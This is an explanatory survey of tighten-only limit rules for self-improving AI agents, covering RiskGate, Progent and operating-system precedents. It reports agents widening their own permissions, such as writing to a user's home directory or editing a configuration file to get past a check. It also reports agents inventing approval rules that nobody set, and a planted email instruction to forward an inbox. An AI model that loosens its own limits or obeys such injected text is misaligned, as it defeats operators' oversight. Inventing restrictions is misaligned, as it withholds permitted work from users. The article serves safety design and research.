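# Constraints that can only be tightened in self-improving AI systems

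## What it means for a system to be able only to tighten its limits

Self-improving AI systems change their own instructions, code, tools or weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and carry the changes into later runs. They usually work under limits on what they may do, such as how much money they may spend, which files they may open and which changes to themselves they may keep. Under a tighten-only rule, a system may make its limits stricter by itself, but only the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system, may relax them.

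A system that revises itself hundreds of times with little supervision has hundreds of chances to drop a safeguard, perhaps by accident, perhaps because the safeguard lowered its score on a test. A rule that the system can only tighten its limits closes off one way for that to happen, and no person has to review each revision. The drawback is that a limit the system sets too tight stays too tight until somebody notices. Most of the work that addresses the rule directly dates from 2026, and much of it consists of definitions and designs that nobody has yet tested in use.

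### The loop of self-improvement

A self-improving system proposes a change to itself, tests it, keeps or rejects it, and starts again from the surviving version. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, add a diagnosis before the proposal, making four stages. Their running example is a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent finds this habit in its records, drafts an instruction to run the tests before submitting, and tries the instruction on coding tasks set aside for the purpose. If the instruction passes, the agent stores it, leaving its weights unchanged. In a second variant, the agent changes the rule that selects past work for its next round of training, which later affects its weights. In a third, it rewrites its procedure for revising such selection rules. Pu and colleagues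 reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems of the third kind, though other writers use it more loosely. In all three variants, the task, the criteria for accepting a change and the budget are set from outside the system and stay fixed.

Self-improving systems often revise their harness, meaning the prompts, notes, tools and rules around a fixed model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for revising the harness: it needs no retraining, it works with models that developers can reach only through a vendor's interface, and a person can read the instructions and code and compare versions. An accepted revision becomes part of the successor, the version of the system that runs from then on. If no proposal passes the test, the old version keeps running. The test may include human approval, and the loop still counts as self-improvement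 by the paper's definition as long as the system builds or selects its revisions from feedback on its own runs.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code the company merged, while choosing which research problems to pursue remained the bottleneck. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys, people still audit the outcomes, even where a machine provides the signal for what counts as an improvement.

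### A limit as a set of permitted actions

Tightening has an exact meaning if a limit is treated as the set of actions it permits. Let *A* be that set before a change and *A′* the set after it. The change is a tightening if *A′* ⊆ *A*, that is, if the new limit permits nothing that the old one forbade. If the new limit permits even one action that the old one forbade, the change is a loosening. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines the permitted set as the actions that satisfy every hard rule and whose risk does not exceed a ceiling. The model then picks the most useful action from that set, so it cannot pick an excluded action, however useful.

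On this definition, a mixed change counts as a loosening. A revision that stops a system from deleting files but lets it send email for the first time may look cautious on balance, but it still permits something new. Adding a condition always tightens, since whatever meets the longer list of conditions also met the shorter one. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026), which describes a guard for agents that operate physical devices such as door locks, states the same test in logical terms, requiring that an automated update imply the old policy. A policy in that design consists of guards, which must all hold, and deny conditions, none of which may match. The example policy for unlocking a front door has six guards and one deny condition. An automated update could add a seventh guard, but it could not remove one of the six if that would allow any unlocking that the old policy refused.

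Allowing a limit only to be tightened doesn't ensure that the original limit was a good one. If a policy's writers forgot to forbid something, a tightened version may still permit it. *A Policy Algebra* makes a similar reservation about its theorem that the gate excludes every action that violates the policy and no action that complies with it. The theorem applies to the policy as written and does not show that the policy is complete.

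Many limits are numerical thresholds, and whether raising or lowering a threshold tightens it depends on what the number measures. A spending ceiling of *c* dollars permits every purchase that costs *c* or less, so lowering *c* shrinks the set of permitted purchases. A minimum test score of *s* for changes to the system permits every change that scores *s* or more, so raising *s* shrinks the set of permitted changes. The rule "the system may only lower its thresholds" would therefore work for the ceiling but would let the system loosen the score requirement. The designer has to record which direction tightens each threshold.

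Suppose a purchasing agent has a ceiling of 100 dollars per purchase. It pays a wrong invoice for 95 dollars and, in response, lowers its ceiling to 80. The rule allows this because the old ceiling already permitted every purchase of 80 dollars or less. A week later, the error turns out to have come from a supplier's typing mistake, unrelated to the amount. The agent still cannot raise the ceiling back to 100. It cannot raise it to 90 either, even though 90 is stricter than the original ceiling, because that would permit an 85-dollar purchase, which the current ceiling forbids. It can ask the operator to raise the ceiling, but until the operator answers, it must refer or skip every purchase between 80 and 100 dollars. If another error leads it to lower the ceiling to 65, it cannot then set a ceiling above 65 on its own.

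Each new limit is therefore compared with the current limit, not the original one. Some related designs differ on this point. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) calls a single-session policy "monotone" if it exposes only what a standing base policy already allows. Because every session is compared with the same base, this test alone would allow a session with a ceiling of 80 to be followed by one with a ceiling of 90, as long as neither exceeded the base of 100. A tighten-only rule would forbid that increase, because its restrictions accumulate.

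The idea has no standard name. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use both "monotonic restriction" and "tighten-only" for RiskGate, a design they have not yet evaluated in experiments. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* uses "monotonic evolution". In mathematics, a "monotonic" quantity moves in only one direction, but the term doesn't specify which.

### Who may move a limit, and which way

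Designers can give a system three kinds of access to a limit. The plainest is none: the limit is fixed as far as the system is concerned, like the externally set acceptance criteria in the coding-agent example. A tighten-only limit gives the system access in one direction. And some limits move both ways without anyone's approval. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies a formula for a limit of this last kind, a threshold τ on the estimated safety cost of an action:

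τ = τ₀ − λ · max(0, ρ − 1)

Here τ₀ is the base value, ρ is an index that exceeds 1 when conditions change fast, and λ sets how strongly the threshold reacts. If τ₀ is 100 and λ is 40, an index of 1.5 lowers the threshold to 80. When the index falls back to 1, the threshold automatically returns to 100. It never rises above 100, so a limit can move both ways and still have a fixed maximum. According to the accompanying proposition, which covers only the tightened phase, replacing a forbidden action with the lowest-risk permitted one does not raise the predicted risk, provided the risk estimates rank the actions correctly up to a bounded error.

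A single system can mix these arrangements. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), which covers the checks an agent's output should pass before release, sorts constraints by how far the system may relax them. For constraints on access to files, networks or tools, the system must block the action or wait for an authorised human decision. Within those limits, it may reorder its work, and it may change layout or wording fairly freely. For example, if a provider fails, the system may reroute through another one inside the approved network, but it may not present stored evidence as live. The prototype implements only a small part of this scheme, namely the fallback for soft formatting constraints and the refusal of out-of-scope file access.

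Operating systems have had one-way limits for more than twenty years, and their manuals describe how each can be undone. The BSD systems, a family of free Unix descendants, have a kernel setting called securelevel. According to OpenBSD's *securelevel* manual page, the superuser, an otherwise almost unrestricted account, may raise the level at any time, but once the system is in secure mode only init, the first process the machine starts, may lower it. NetBSD's *secmodel securelevel* page gives init the same privilege. On FreeBSD, an administrator who wants to remove the restrictions must edit a configuration file and reboot, according to *Chapter 13. Security* of an archived FAQ, which adds that the protection fails if an attacker can run code before the level takes effect. OpenBSD also documents a kernel debugger that can change the level unless the administrator locks it. Another OpenBSD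 mechanism, pledge, lets a program declare which groups of system operations it will need, and later declarations can only shorten the list. However, according to OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* page, a new program that it launches starts without any pledge unless the first program set promises for it in advance. On Linux, a process can use seccomp filters to restrict the requests it may make to the kernel. It can add more filters but cannot remove any it has installed, as Kerrisk (2023) notes in his course slides, *Seccomp*. According to the Linux manual's *seccomp(2)* page, the filters pass to child processes and remain in place when a process launches a new program. A companion flag, no_new_privs, behaves the same way, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Running a program without a filter requires starting it afresh from a process that never had that filter.

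These precedents also differ in whom they bind. Pledge restricts a program but not the person using it. Securelevel restricts even the machine's administrator for as long as the machine runs, because, according to the OpenBSD manual, it is a last line of defence in case someone takes over the superuser account. The AI designs differ in the same way. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, the owner can approve any relaxation, so the one-way rule binds only the automated updates. *Beyond Object Validation* also binds humans on a few constraints. A human exception may authorise one particular release where the policy permits it, but it may not silently relax the integrity of signatures or the truthfulness of evidence. A rule that also binds operators gives some protection against an operator who is hasty or deceived, but it makes honest mistakes harder to correct.

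The purchasing agent's ceiling limits its actions, while the acceptance gate is the test that a proposed self-change must pass before the system keeps it. A change can pass the gate and still loosen a limit on actions. Suppose the gate requires a task score of 72, and a revision removes the agent's habit of asking for confirmation before it pays. The agent now finishes more tasks and its score rises from 70 to 75, so the revision passes. The gate has worked as intended, but the agent has lost a safeguard. Pu and colleagues hold that better task scores alone do not justify relaxing requirements on behaviour, and that any change to such requirements needs authorisation and a fresh assessment.

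Protecting the gate does not by itself protect the other limits. Wei and colleagues let a candidate revision rewrite the critics and provisional checks inside the harness but keep the final assessment, including its scoring and records, out of the candidate's reach. The harness under revision, as they describe it, also includes sandboxes, permissions and approvals, which limit actions, so they also ask for independent safeguards on runtime privileges and consequential actions. A designer can apply a tighten-only rule to the gate or to limits on actions. A spending ceiling that is too strict blocks some purchases, while an overly strict gate can stop the system from improving at all.

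### Four positions

Writers on these systems disagree about how limits should move. Some would let the system tighten its limits but leave all loosening to the operator, because they expect a mistaken loosening to do more harm than a mistaken tightening. Others would let limits move both ways in response to evidence, since conditions change and a limit that never relaxes gradually comes to block actions it should allow. A stricter proposal is to leave every change to people. Still others argue that nobody should rely on a rule about which way limits can move, because a system that can rewrite itself may produce a successor that the rule no longer binds.

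## The case for letting the system tighten its limits but not loosen them

The case for a tighten-only rule rests on two claims, both of which Marín and Chaudhary make for RiskGate, the design that specifies the rule most fully. First, if a system can loosen its own limits, anyone who can influence the system has a way to get a limit removed. Second, the operator can usually repair the damage from a limit that was too tight, but often cannot if the limit was too loose.

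RiskGate is software that monitors an AI agent, such as one that moves money for a bank, and blocks some of its actions. It is meant for agents that have valid permissions but whose behaviour has changed, perhaps because a vendor updated the model or an attacker has been feeding it misleading input. RiskGate is self-improving only in a limited sense, because it revises the thresholds for its own later runs but not its code or weights.

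### How RiskGate moves its thresholds

RiskGate has four thresholds, and lowering any of them makes it stricter. Two limit drift, which is how far the agent's recent mix of transaction outcomes or tool calls has moved from a reference mix. RiskGate measures drift in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third threshold limits the gap in block rates between customer groups, and the fourth limits instability in RiskGate's own learning component.

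A component called the Autopilot adjusts the thresholds, subject to a property that Marín and Chaudhary label P3, or monotonic restriction. For every intervention *I*:

V_after(*I*) ⊆ V_before(*I*)

Here V is the set of behavioural states that satisfy all the constraints. This is the subset test for tightening again, applied to states of behaviour instead of single actions. If *u* is the current list of four thresholds, the Autopilot's allowed moves are:

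R = {*u′* : *u′* ≤ *u*} ∪ {STOP}

The inequality must hold for each threshold separately. Suppose the thresholds are 0.40, 0.085, 0.25 and 3.0. The Autopilot may lower the first to 0.30, but it may not raise the third to 0.28 in exchange, even if the trade looks good. It may always leave all four unchanged. STOP halts the agent and hands the case to people.

To choose among these moves, RiskGate computes a margin for each threshold:

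margin = (threshold − measured value) / threshold

Each margin is 1 when the measured value is zero, 0 when it reaches the threshold and negative beyond that. The overall index is a weighted average of the margins, with weights of 0.5 for drift, 0.3 for the gap between groups and 0.2 for stability. The Autopilot tightens the threshold closest to violation if the index falls below 0.3, if any margin is zero or negative, or if the index's recent trend would bring it to zero too soon. Otherwise, it leaves the thresholds unchanged. Each threshold has a preset floor. If the system is at the edge of its limits and further tightening would go below the floor, the Autopilot selects STOP.

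The trend forecast can overestimate the time left before a margin reaches zero. In a worked example about loan applications, only the margin for the gap between groups is shrinking, and it would reach zero in about 181 operations. The forecast from the averaged index gives 1,219 operations, because the two healthy margins raise the average. Marín and Chaudhary call this forecast conservative, but an overestimate errs on the unsafe side. They rely on the individual margins to catch such cases.

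Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the Autopilot always has an allowed move, and that from any starting point some sequence of allowed moves keeps the system either within its limits or stopped. In the proof, the Autopilot leaves the thresholds alone until the system reaches the edge of its limits, then selects STOP. The theorem would also hold if the Autopilot could raise thresholds, because adding options would not remove the moves it already has. The theorem therefore addresses the concern that a one-way rule might leave the system without moves, but it gives no reason to adopt such a rule.

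Marín and Chaudhary describe the theorem as deliberately weak and do not claim that the system can avoid stopping. Tightening lowers the drift threshold, which blocks more actions and so should push the agent's behaviour back towards the reference mix. To stay within its limits without ever selecting STOP, the Autopilot would have to tighten fast enough to outpace the drift. They write this condition as ν ≥ *C*·β, where ν is the fastest possible rate of tightening, β is the fastest rate at which risk grows from outside causes, and *C* is a constant that depends on the margins and on how strongly blocking responds to the threshold. They leave the check on real traffic to later work.

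Tightening also makes the system look less healthy. With drift at 0.30 and a threshold of 0.40, the margin is 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.32 cuts the margin to about 0.06, although the agent is behaving the same way. The smaller margin can trigger another tightening, which is one way over-restriction builds up. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the distortion and accept it because it errs towards caution.

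### What a raised threshold hides

The main argument for the rule follows from the same formula. Suppose the drift threshold is 0.40 and the agent's drift has reached 0.50. The margin is (0.40 − 0.50) / 0.40 = −0.25, so the agent is outside its limits, and RiskGate blocks its actions and tightens further. If an attacker gets the threshold raised to 1.0, the margin becomes (1.0 − 0.50) / 1.0 = +0.50. RiskGate's default settings treat any drift margin above 0.3 as comfortably safe, so the blocking and the warning both stop even though the agent's behaviour has not changed.

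Marín and Chaudhary argue that this cannot happen under P3, because no intervention can raise the threshold. A manipulated Autopilot could only make the reading more pessimistic.

The argument depends on RiskGate using the same threshold to decide which actions go through and to measure how far the agent has drifted. A designer could instead measure drift against a fixed value of 0.40. The margin would then stay at −0.25 after the threshold rose, and the operator would still get a warning. But with the threshold at 1.0, the agent's actions would go through until somebody responded, whereas a tighten-only rule would keep blocking them.

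Marín and Chaudhary concede that an attacker who understands the drift measure could also keep the agent's behaviour just below the threshold without changing it. The measure counts types of tool call, so it would also miss a change in the destination or size of payments if the agent kept using the same tools. P3 does not prevent either method.

For these reasons Marín and Chaudhary call P3 "the weakest theoretical link" in their framework. P3 eliminates one known attack by construction, but they have no bound on how wrong RiskGate's risk estimates could become under other attacks. They argue that a system needs P3 but do not fully prove it, and their proposition covers only systems that estimate risk the way theirs does.

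The two worked scenarios use assumed numbers rather than measurements, and neither includes an attack on a threshold. In one, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 each to the same destination, because transfers of $5,000 or more need a second approval. A rule about sequences of transfers blocks the fifth, and the drift threshold plays no part. In the other, the loan application scenario, the trouble comes from RiskGate's own learning rather than an outside attacker.

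### Outsiders, slow drift and blocked tasks

A tighten-only rule could guard against three problems, and the evidence for each is different. Outsiders might induce the system to relax a limit, limits might loosen gradually through small and reasonable changes, or the system might relax a limit because the limit blocks its task.

Outsiders can most easily get an agent's limits loosened when the agent reads text that other people wrote. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. To do so, the agent must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service, which requires permissions that the original request did not mention. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The legitimate and hostile reasons for wider permissions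 both reach the agent as text that a tool returns.

In Progent, a language model proposes changes to the agent's permissions during a task. A proposal that only removes permissions takes effect at once, and one that adds any permission waits for an approver. The planted email might fool the model into proposing the new permission, but the permission would not take effect unless the approver accepted it.

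On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. This result provides little evidence about the one-way rule, because Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the approver accept every request. The permissions the model wrote at the start of each task, before it had read anything hostile, were enough to cut the rate to 2.5 percent. The experiment provides better evidence that the rule would add little work for a human approver, since only 6 percent of the proposed updates needed approval.

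Attackers may also target the procedure an operator uses to relax limits. Marín and Chaudhary point to emergency overrides, which an attacker with stolen credentials can use to weaken a defence that still appears to be switched on. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a design that gives AI agents more economic power as they pass robustness tests. It identifies a similar risk if agents can vote on the pass marks, because a coordinated group could vote to lower them. Its theorem that the economy's overall safety never declines assumes that the pass marks never fall, so something else has to enforce that one-way rule.

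Limits can also loosen gradually without any attacker. If a purchasing agent raised its 100-dollar ceiling by 5 percent at each of 40 revisions, the ceiling would end at about 704 dollars, though no single increase would look alarming. A tighten-only rule blocks the first increase.

The rule does not help if the agent changes while its limits stay the same. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a coding agent that a user has authorised to diagnose a failing test. The agent stores some untrusted output as a rule for later use, replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to another agent that releases software. The later version inherits permissions the user granted to the earlier one. Because no limit has changed, a tighten-only rule does not detect the problem. RiskGate's drift measure would partly cover this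 case if the agent's mix of tool calls changed. Zhang and Zhang instead list the changes under which each permission stays valid, and any other change suspends it.

One reason to distrust a system's own case for loosening its limits is that the evidence, such as test results, error rates and records of past success, often comes from the same session that would gain the wider permissions. A system that can influence this evidence can influence its own permissions, even if it isn't trying to. This matters more for self-improving systems, because they choose their revisions using feedback from their own runs.

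In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user sets a ceiling on what the agent may do, and nothing the agent produces can raise it. Permissions below the ceiling may shrink freely and may grow again if specified evidence supports it. A strict tighten-only rule is more demanding because it also bars that growth. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects stay under the ceiling, assuming that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates what an action will do. Like Marín and Chaudhary, they report no measurements.

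The best measurements are of systems that relax a limit because it blocks a task. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) studied Dispach, software for running agents that can edit their own configuration. A user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the user's home directory to its list of writable locations and then created the file.

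To find out how often this happens, Hossain and Mahmud wrote requests that could lead an agent to change a protected setting. Some named the change, and others described only an outcome it would produce. With no safeguard, the main model they tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, saved a change to a protected setting in 25 of 72 cases, 17 after requests that named the change and 8 after requests that did not. For example, when the user asked to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, the model opened the agent to the local network in five of six tries. The original incident did not recur in 24 tries.

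All the requests told the agent that it could change its settings, and each of the eight unnamed changes did what the user had literally asked for. Hossain and Mahmud therefore describe the behaviour as compliance, not initiative. A model can behave this way without wanting freedom from its limits, as long as widening a limit is the shortest way to do what the user asked.

Telling the model not to change protected settings worked only in part. An instruction that listed the settings by name stopped every request that used those names, but made no difference to requests that described an outcome. An instruction that described the forbidden effects had the opposite pattern. A check inside the configuration tool worked better. With the check in place, agents across the two main models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases, and none was saved. An agent with command-line access could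 still bypass the check by editing the configuration file directly.

However, this check is stricter than a tighten-only rule. It refuses any new value for five of the six protected settings, because the tool cannot always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one. The results support preventing the system from loosening its limits, but they don't show whether letting it tighten them has any benefit.

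### Which mistakes can be undone

Marín and Chaudhary argue that setting a limit too tight and setting it too loose are different kinds of error. If a limit is too tight, the system blocks a legitimate operation until a person reviews it and lets it go ahead. If a limit is too loose, money leaves the account or data leaks before anyone reviews the operation. They call over-restriction costly but reversible and under-restriction cheap but irreversible. They regard this difference as structural, meaning that no choice of settings can remove it.

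This is plausible for payments and data disclosures, the actions RiskGate mostly deals with. It fails when acting late is as bad as not acting. Suppose a security agent that disconnects infected computers from a network responds to a false alarm by lowering its limit from 50 disconnections an hour to 5. The next infection is real and spreads to 200 machines while the agent waits for permission. The operator can restore the old limit in a minute, but that does not bring back the files on those machines. Restoring the limit could also come too late for an agent that approves urgent medical treatment, or one that orders a replacement part for a freezer full of vaccines.

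Even in the loan scenario, the harm comes from too much blocking. The block rate for applicants from a minority group climbs from 12 to 38 percent over 500 applications, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12 percent. A later review could reverse the refusals, but by then some applicants might have lost the house they wanted to buy. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop that can produce this result, in which RiskGate applies stricter thresholds to a group because it has little data about them. The stricter thresholds lead to more blocks, which then look like evidence of more anomalies. Tightening the drift threshold would reinforce that loop.

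Tightening is also defined by comparing sets of permitted actions, so a system that refuses to act always complies. A tighten-only rule can ensure that the system does nothing that was forbidden before, but it cannot ensure that the system still does what safety requires. A designer can reduce this problem by listing protective actions that no tightening may remove. RiskGate's floors serve a similar purpose for thresholds, but they offer no protection once the Autopilot selects STOP.

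A tighten-only rule can also give attackers a new target. An attacker who cannot get a limit loosened may be able to trigger enough false alarms to drive the thresholds down to their floors and halt the agent. Halting a payments agent is a nuisance that the operator can reverse, but halting the security agent could be the first stage of the attack.

The asymmetry therefore supports a one-way rule for limits where a refusal causes little more than delay. It is not enough to decide whether the rule should also cover limits on actions that prevent harm, and one system may have both kinds of limits.

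Marín and Chaudhary also use the asymmetry to reject part of a rival approach, Agent Behavioral Contracts, whose contracts include a recovery step. They interpret recovery in a threshold-based system as raising the threshold after a violation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) instead defines recovery as corrective actions that the agent takes after breaking a soft constraint. For example, an agent that writes too long a message can recover by sending a shorter one, without changing any limit. The objection therefore applies only to systems that recover by changing their limits.

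### The learner that can raise the threshold

The Autopilot is not the only part of RiskGate that sets drift thresholds. A learning component also chooses among seven or eight preset values, using a method known as discounted UCB1. It keeps a running average of the reward that each value has earned, gives recent results more weight, and adds a bonus for values that it has seldom tried. It then picks the value with the highest total. The rewards depend on whether RiskGate blocked an action and whether the action later turned out to be anomalous:

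| | RiskGate blocks the action | RiskGate allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| The action is anomalous | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| The action is legitimate | −2.0 | +0.5 |

Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather overestimate risk, and accept some false alarms, than underestimate it. They cite the two penalties as the formal expression of this preference, but the penalty is 2.0 for a false alarm and only 1.0 for a miss, which is backwards. They cite the same numbers again in the five-transfer scenario, this time to reflect the principle that missed fraud costs far more than blocked legitimate payments.

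Once the rewards for correct decisions are included, the table favors neither blocking nor allowing. Blocking an anomalous action earns 2.5 more than allowing it, and allowing a legitimate action earns 2.5 more than blocking it. If *p* is the probability that an action is anomalous, blocking has the higher expected reward when 2.5*p* > 2.5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 50 percent. Maximizing these rewards therefore means making as few wrong decisions as possible, with both kinds of error counted as equally bad. If a missed fraud were ten times as bad as a false alarm, blocking would be the better choice at any probability above about 9 percent. The Autopilot's one-way rule reflects the caution that Marín and Chaudhary describe, but the learner's rewards do not.

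In the loan scenario, the Autopilot responds to the growing gap between groups by raising the false-alarm penalty relative to the miss penalty and adding a penalty for the gap itself. Marín and Chaudhary call this a tighten-only intervention, but the first change alone tends to raise the threshold, which is a loosening under P3's definition. If the false-alarm penalty rose from 2.0 to 3.0, blocking would be worthwhile only when *p* exceeded about 58 percent, so the learner would favour higher thresholds. That may be a sensible remedy for applicants whom RiskGate blocks too often.

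As described, the learner can choose a higher threshold than the current one. The formula for the choice has no condition against this, and the bonus for neglected values will sometimes favour a higher threshold. Marín and Chaudhary list the learner and human adjustment as slower ways to reduce restriction that are compatible with P3. But elsewhere they write that designs that comply with P3 have no way to relax limits while running, and that the Autopilot refers every case for relaxation to a person.

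The two descriptions are consistent only if P3 is read narrowly. Marín and Chaudhary limit their formal analysis to a single evaluation, or one pass of a proposed action through RiskGate's checks. Within a pass, a check can turn "allow" into "block" but never the reverse, so an action goes ahead only if every check allows it. The learner chooses the threshold before the drift check runs, so it can pick 0.40 in one pass and 1.0 in the next, and each pass still satisfies the property. But an attacker can work across many passes, and the argument from manipulation was about a threshold that rises over time. As the paper describes it, the one-way rule applies to the Autopilot and to each separate evaluation, but not to RiskGate as a whole.

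This reopens the route that the rule was meant to close. An attacker could send a long run of odd but harmless transactions. RiskGate would block many of them, and investigators would later mark those blocks as false alarms. Each false alarm would lower the low threshold's reward by 2.0 points, so the learner would eventually move to a higher threshold. The attack would be slow, because the investigators' verdicts can take hours to months. RiskGate also has an emergency switch that restores conservative fixed thresholds if the rewards or the learner's choices become erratic, but a patient attacker might not trigger it.

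Marín and Chaudhary could close the gap by barring the learner from any value above the Autopilot's current setting. The learner could then move up and down beneath that cap, much as permissions do beneath the ceiling in Zhang and Zhang's model. Barring it from every upward move would be simpler to state but would defeat the purpose of having a learner. UCB1 has to try each value at least once to estimate how well it works, and under a strict one-way rule it could never leave the lowest threshold after trying it.

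## The case for letting evidence loosen limits as well as tighten them

Marín and Chaudhary concede that under their own rule "the Autopilot cannot correct over-restriction". Any system that sets limits from data will sometimes set one too tight by chance. If it can move the limit both ways, it can use the next round of data to correct the mistake. Under a tighten-only rule, the mistake stays until the operator steps in, and later errors in the same direction add to it.

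### How random error becomes strictness

Suppose a system gives every action a risk score and blocks any action that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. The scores of legitimate actions follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The right threshold is 70, two standard deviations above the average, which blocks 2.3 percent of legitimate actions. The system has to estimate this threshold from new data in each cycle, and its estimates are right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points.

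A tighten-only system adopts an estimate only if it is lower than the current threshold. After *n* cycles, its threshold is therefore the lowest of *n* estimates. On average, the lowest of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 lies 2.51 below it. With errors of 5 points, that gives these results:

| Cycles | Average threshold | Legitimate actions blocked at that threshold |
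|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 62.3 | 11% |
| 100 | 57.5 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53.8 | 35% |

The actions are the same throughout and no estimate is biased, so the limit tightens only because the rule keeps the errors that make it stricter and discards those that would have cancelled them. This tightening is hard to notice. The chance that cycle *n* brings a new lowest estimate is 1/*n*, so in 100 cycles the system tightens the limit only about four times after its first estimate, by roughly three points each time.

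These figures are calculated, not measured on a working system, and they assume that each cycle's error is independent of the others. A system can slow the drift by pooling its data. If each estimate uses all the data collected since the start, the errors shrink as the data grow, and the average threshold never falls below about 67, where the system blocks 4.5 percent of legitimate actions. But pooling only helps if the right threshold stays the same. If a wave of fraud makes 60 the right threshold in December and 70 is right again in January, a tighten-only system that correctly followed the December evidence would keep blocking 16 percent of legitimate actions.

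A two-way rule has no such drift. If the system adopts every estimate, its threshold averages 70 after 10 cycles and after 1,000. The threshold is still too loose about half the time, but the system can reduce the random error by averaging the last 25 estimates, which cuts the standard deviation from 5 points to 1.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the estimates share. Suppose that an attacker, or a reward for finishing more tasks, pushes every estimate up by 10 points. The two-way threshold rises to 80 and stays there while the pressure lasts. If the scores of dangerous actions average 75 with a standard deviation of 5, a threshold of 70 stops 84 percent of them and a threshold of 80 stops only 16 percent. A tighten-only system that started at 70 would not have moved up. The two-way system does better when the pressure is in the other direction, because after a burst of false alarms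 it can recover once the alarms stop, while the tighten-only system stays at the stricter threshold.

The choice therefore depends partly on whether a system's estimates are mostly noisy, which favours a two-way rule, or mostly biased towards looseness, which favours a tighten-only rule. An operator can often measure noise by repeating the estimate on fresh data. Bias is harder to find this way because the repeated estimates will all share it.

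### When strictness produces its own evidence

The calculation also assumed that a strict threshold does not affect the next estimate. That assumption fails if the system counts its own blocks as anomalies. Suppose the system above lowers its threshold by 5 points whenever it blocks more than 2.3 percent of actions. It is stable at 70. A single mistaken step to 65 raises the share of blocked actions to 6.7 percent, which the system counts as a rise in anomalies even though the behaviour it monitors has not changed. It then moves to 60, where it blocks 16 percent, and to 55, where it blocks 31 percent.

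The loan scenario from Marín and Chaudhary shows how long such a loop could run before anyone noticed. Minority applicants make up 12 percent of the 500 applications. The test for unequal treatment needs at least 30 of them, which takes 250 applications, and the difference becomes statistically significant only at about application 408. Even then, RiskGate would not raise an alert, because its rule also requires a gap of more than 25 percentage points, and the gap in the cumulative block rates used for the test is only about 11 points. In the scenario, the Autopilot intervenes earlier, at application 300, because of a separate target for the gap between groups.

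The scenario is a calculation of when each alarm would respond if the group's block rate climbed in a straight line, so none of this is evidence that the loop happens in practice.

Permission to loosen limits can break the loop only if the system also gets evidence from outside it. In the loan scenario, the excess strictness comes from RiskGate's learner, the component that can move thresholds in either direction. A two-way system that treats its own blocks as anomalies will keep tightening. Outside evidence could come from an independent review of a random sample of blocked actions. For low-stakes actions, the system could also let through a small random share of those it would otherwise block and record what happens.

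### Restrictions that nobody set

Limits written in words can also tighten by mistake. When a long-running agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a summary, drops most of the history and continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether these summaries contain rules that nobody had set. The experiments used small open-weight models and synthetic tasks in record-keeping, reporting and coding. Each task came with a ledger of which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden. Chu counted a restriction as unsupported if it added a requirement to an action the ledger allowed freely, and no rule or request contained that requirement. In one case, an agent wrote that it had to request approval before publishing a draft on an internal wiki, although the ledger let it publish there freely.

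On the tasks used to develop the study, 5.0 percent of summaries contained an unsupported restriction. In most of these cases, the agent had earlier concluded that an ordinary action needed approval. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' instructions with one explaining where approval requirements come from, and the share fell to 1.8 percent. On new tasks, the same edit cut the share from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. The agents requested the approvals that the ledger did require about as often as before, so the edit reduced mistaken strictness without much loss of proper caution.

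It is less certain that the invented restrictions change what an agent does next. On the development tasks, replacing them with neutral filler cut the share of runs in which the next instance asked for confirmation from 98 to 59 percent. A test Chu had specified in advance did not reproduce this on new tasks. Runs with a confirmation request fell from 126 to 119 out of 148, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.58). A follow-up found a fragile effect (*p* = 0.027). Many restrictions on the new tasks seemed to come from a real refusal. The agent had asked to act on the wrong target, been refused, and then treated the right target as restricted too. Deleting the sentence that stated the restriction left the refusal's effect in place, but stating the true permission stopped most of the confirmation requests.

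The summaries also contained false permissions. In one set of new tasks, the model gpt-oss-20b wrote 1,094 summaries, of which 26 contained an unsupported restriction and 14 an unsupported permission. Across two sets of replays, replacing the false permissions with filler reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, though Chu chose that pooled comparison after seeing the data. A tighten-only rule applied to the summaries would reject the 14 false permissions but keep the 26 false restrictions. Checking each summary against the ledger could correct both, because the ledger records the true permissions and the agent does not write it. A two-way rule needs such a record.

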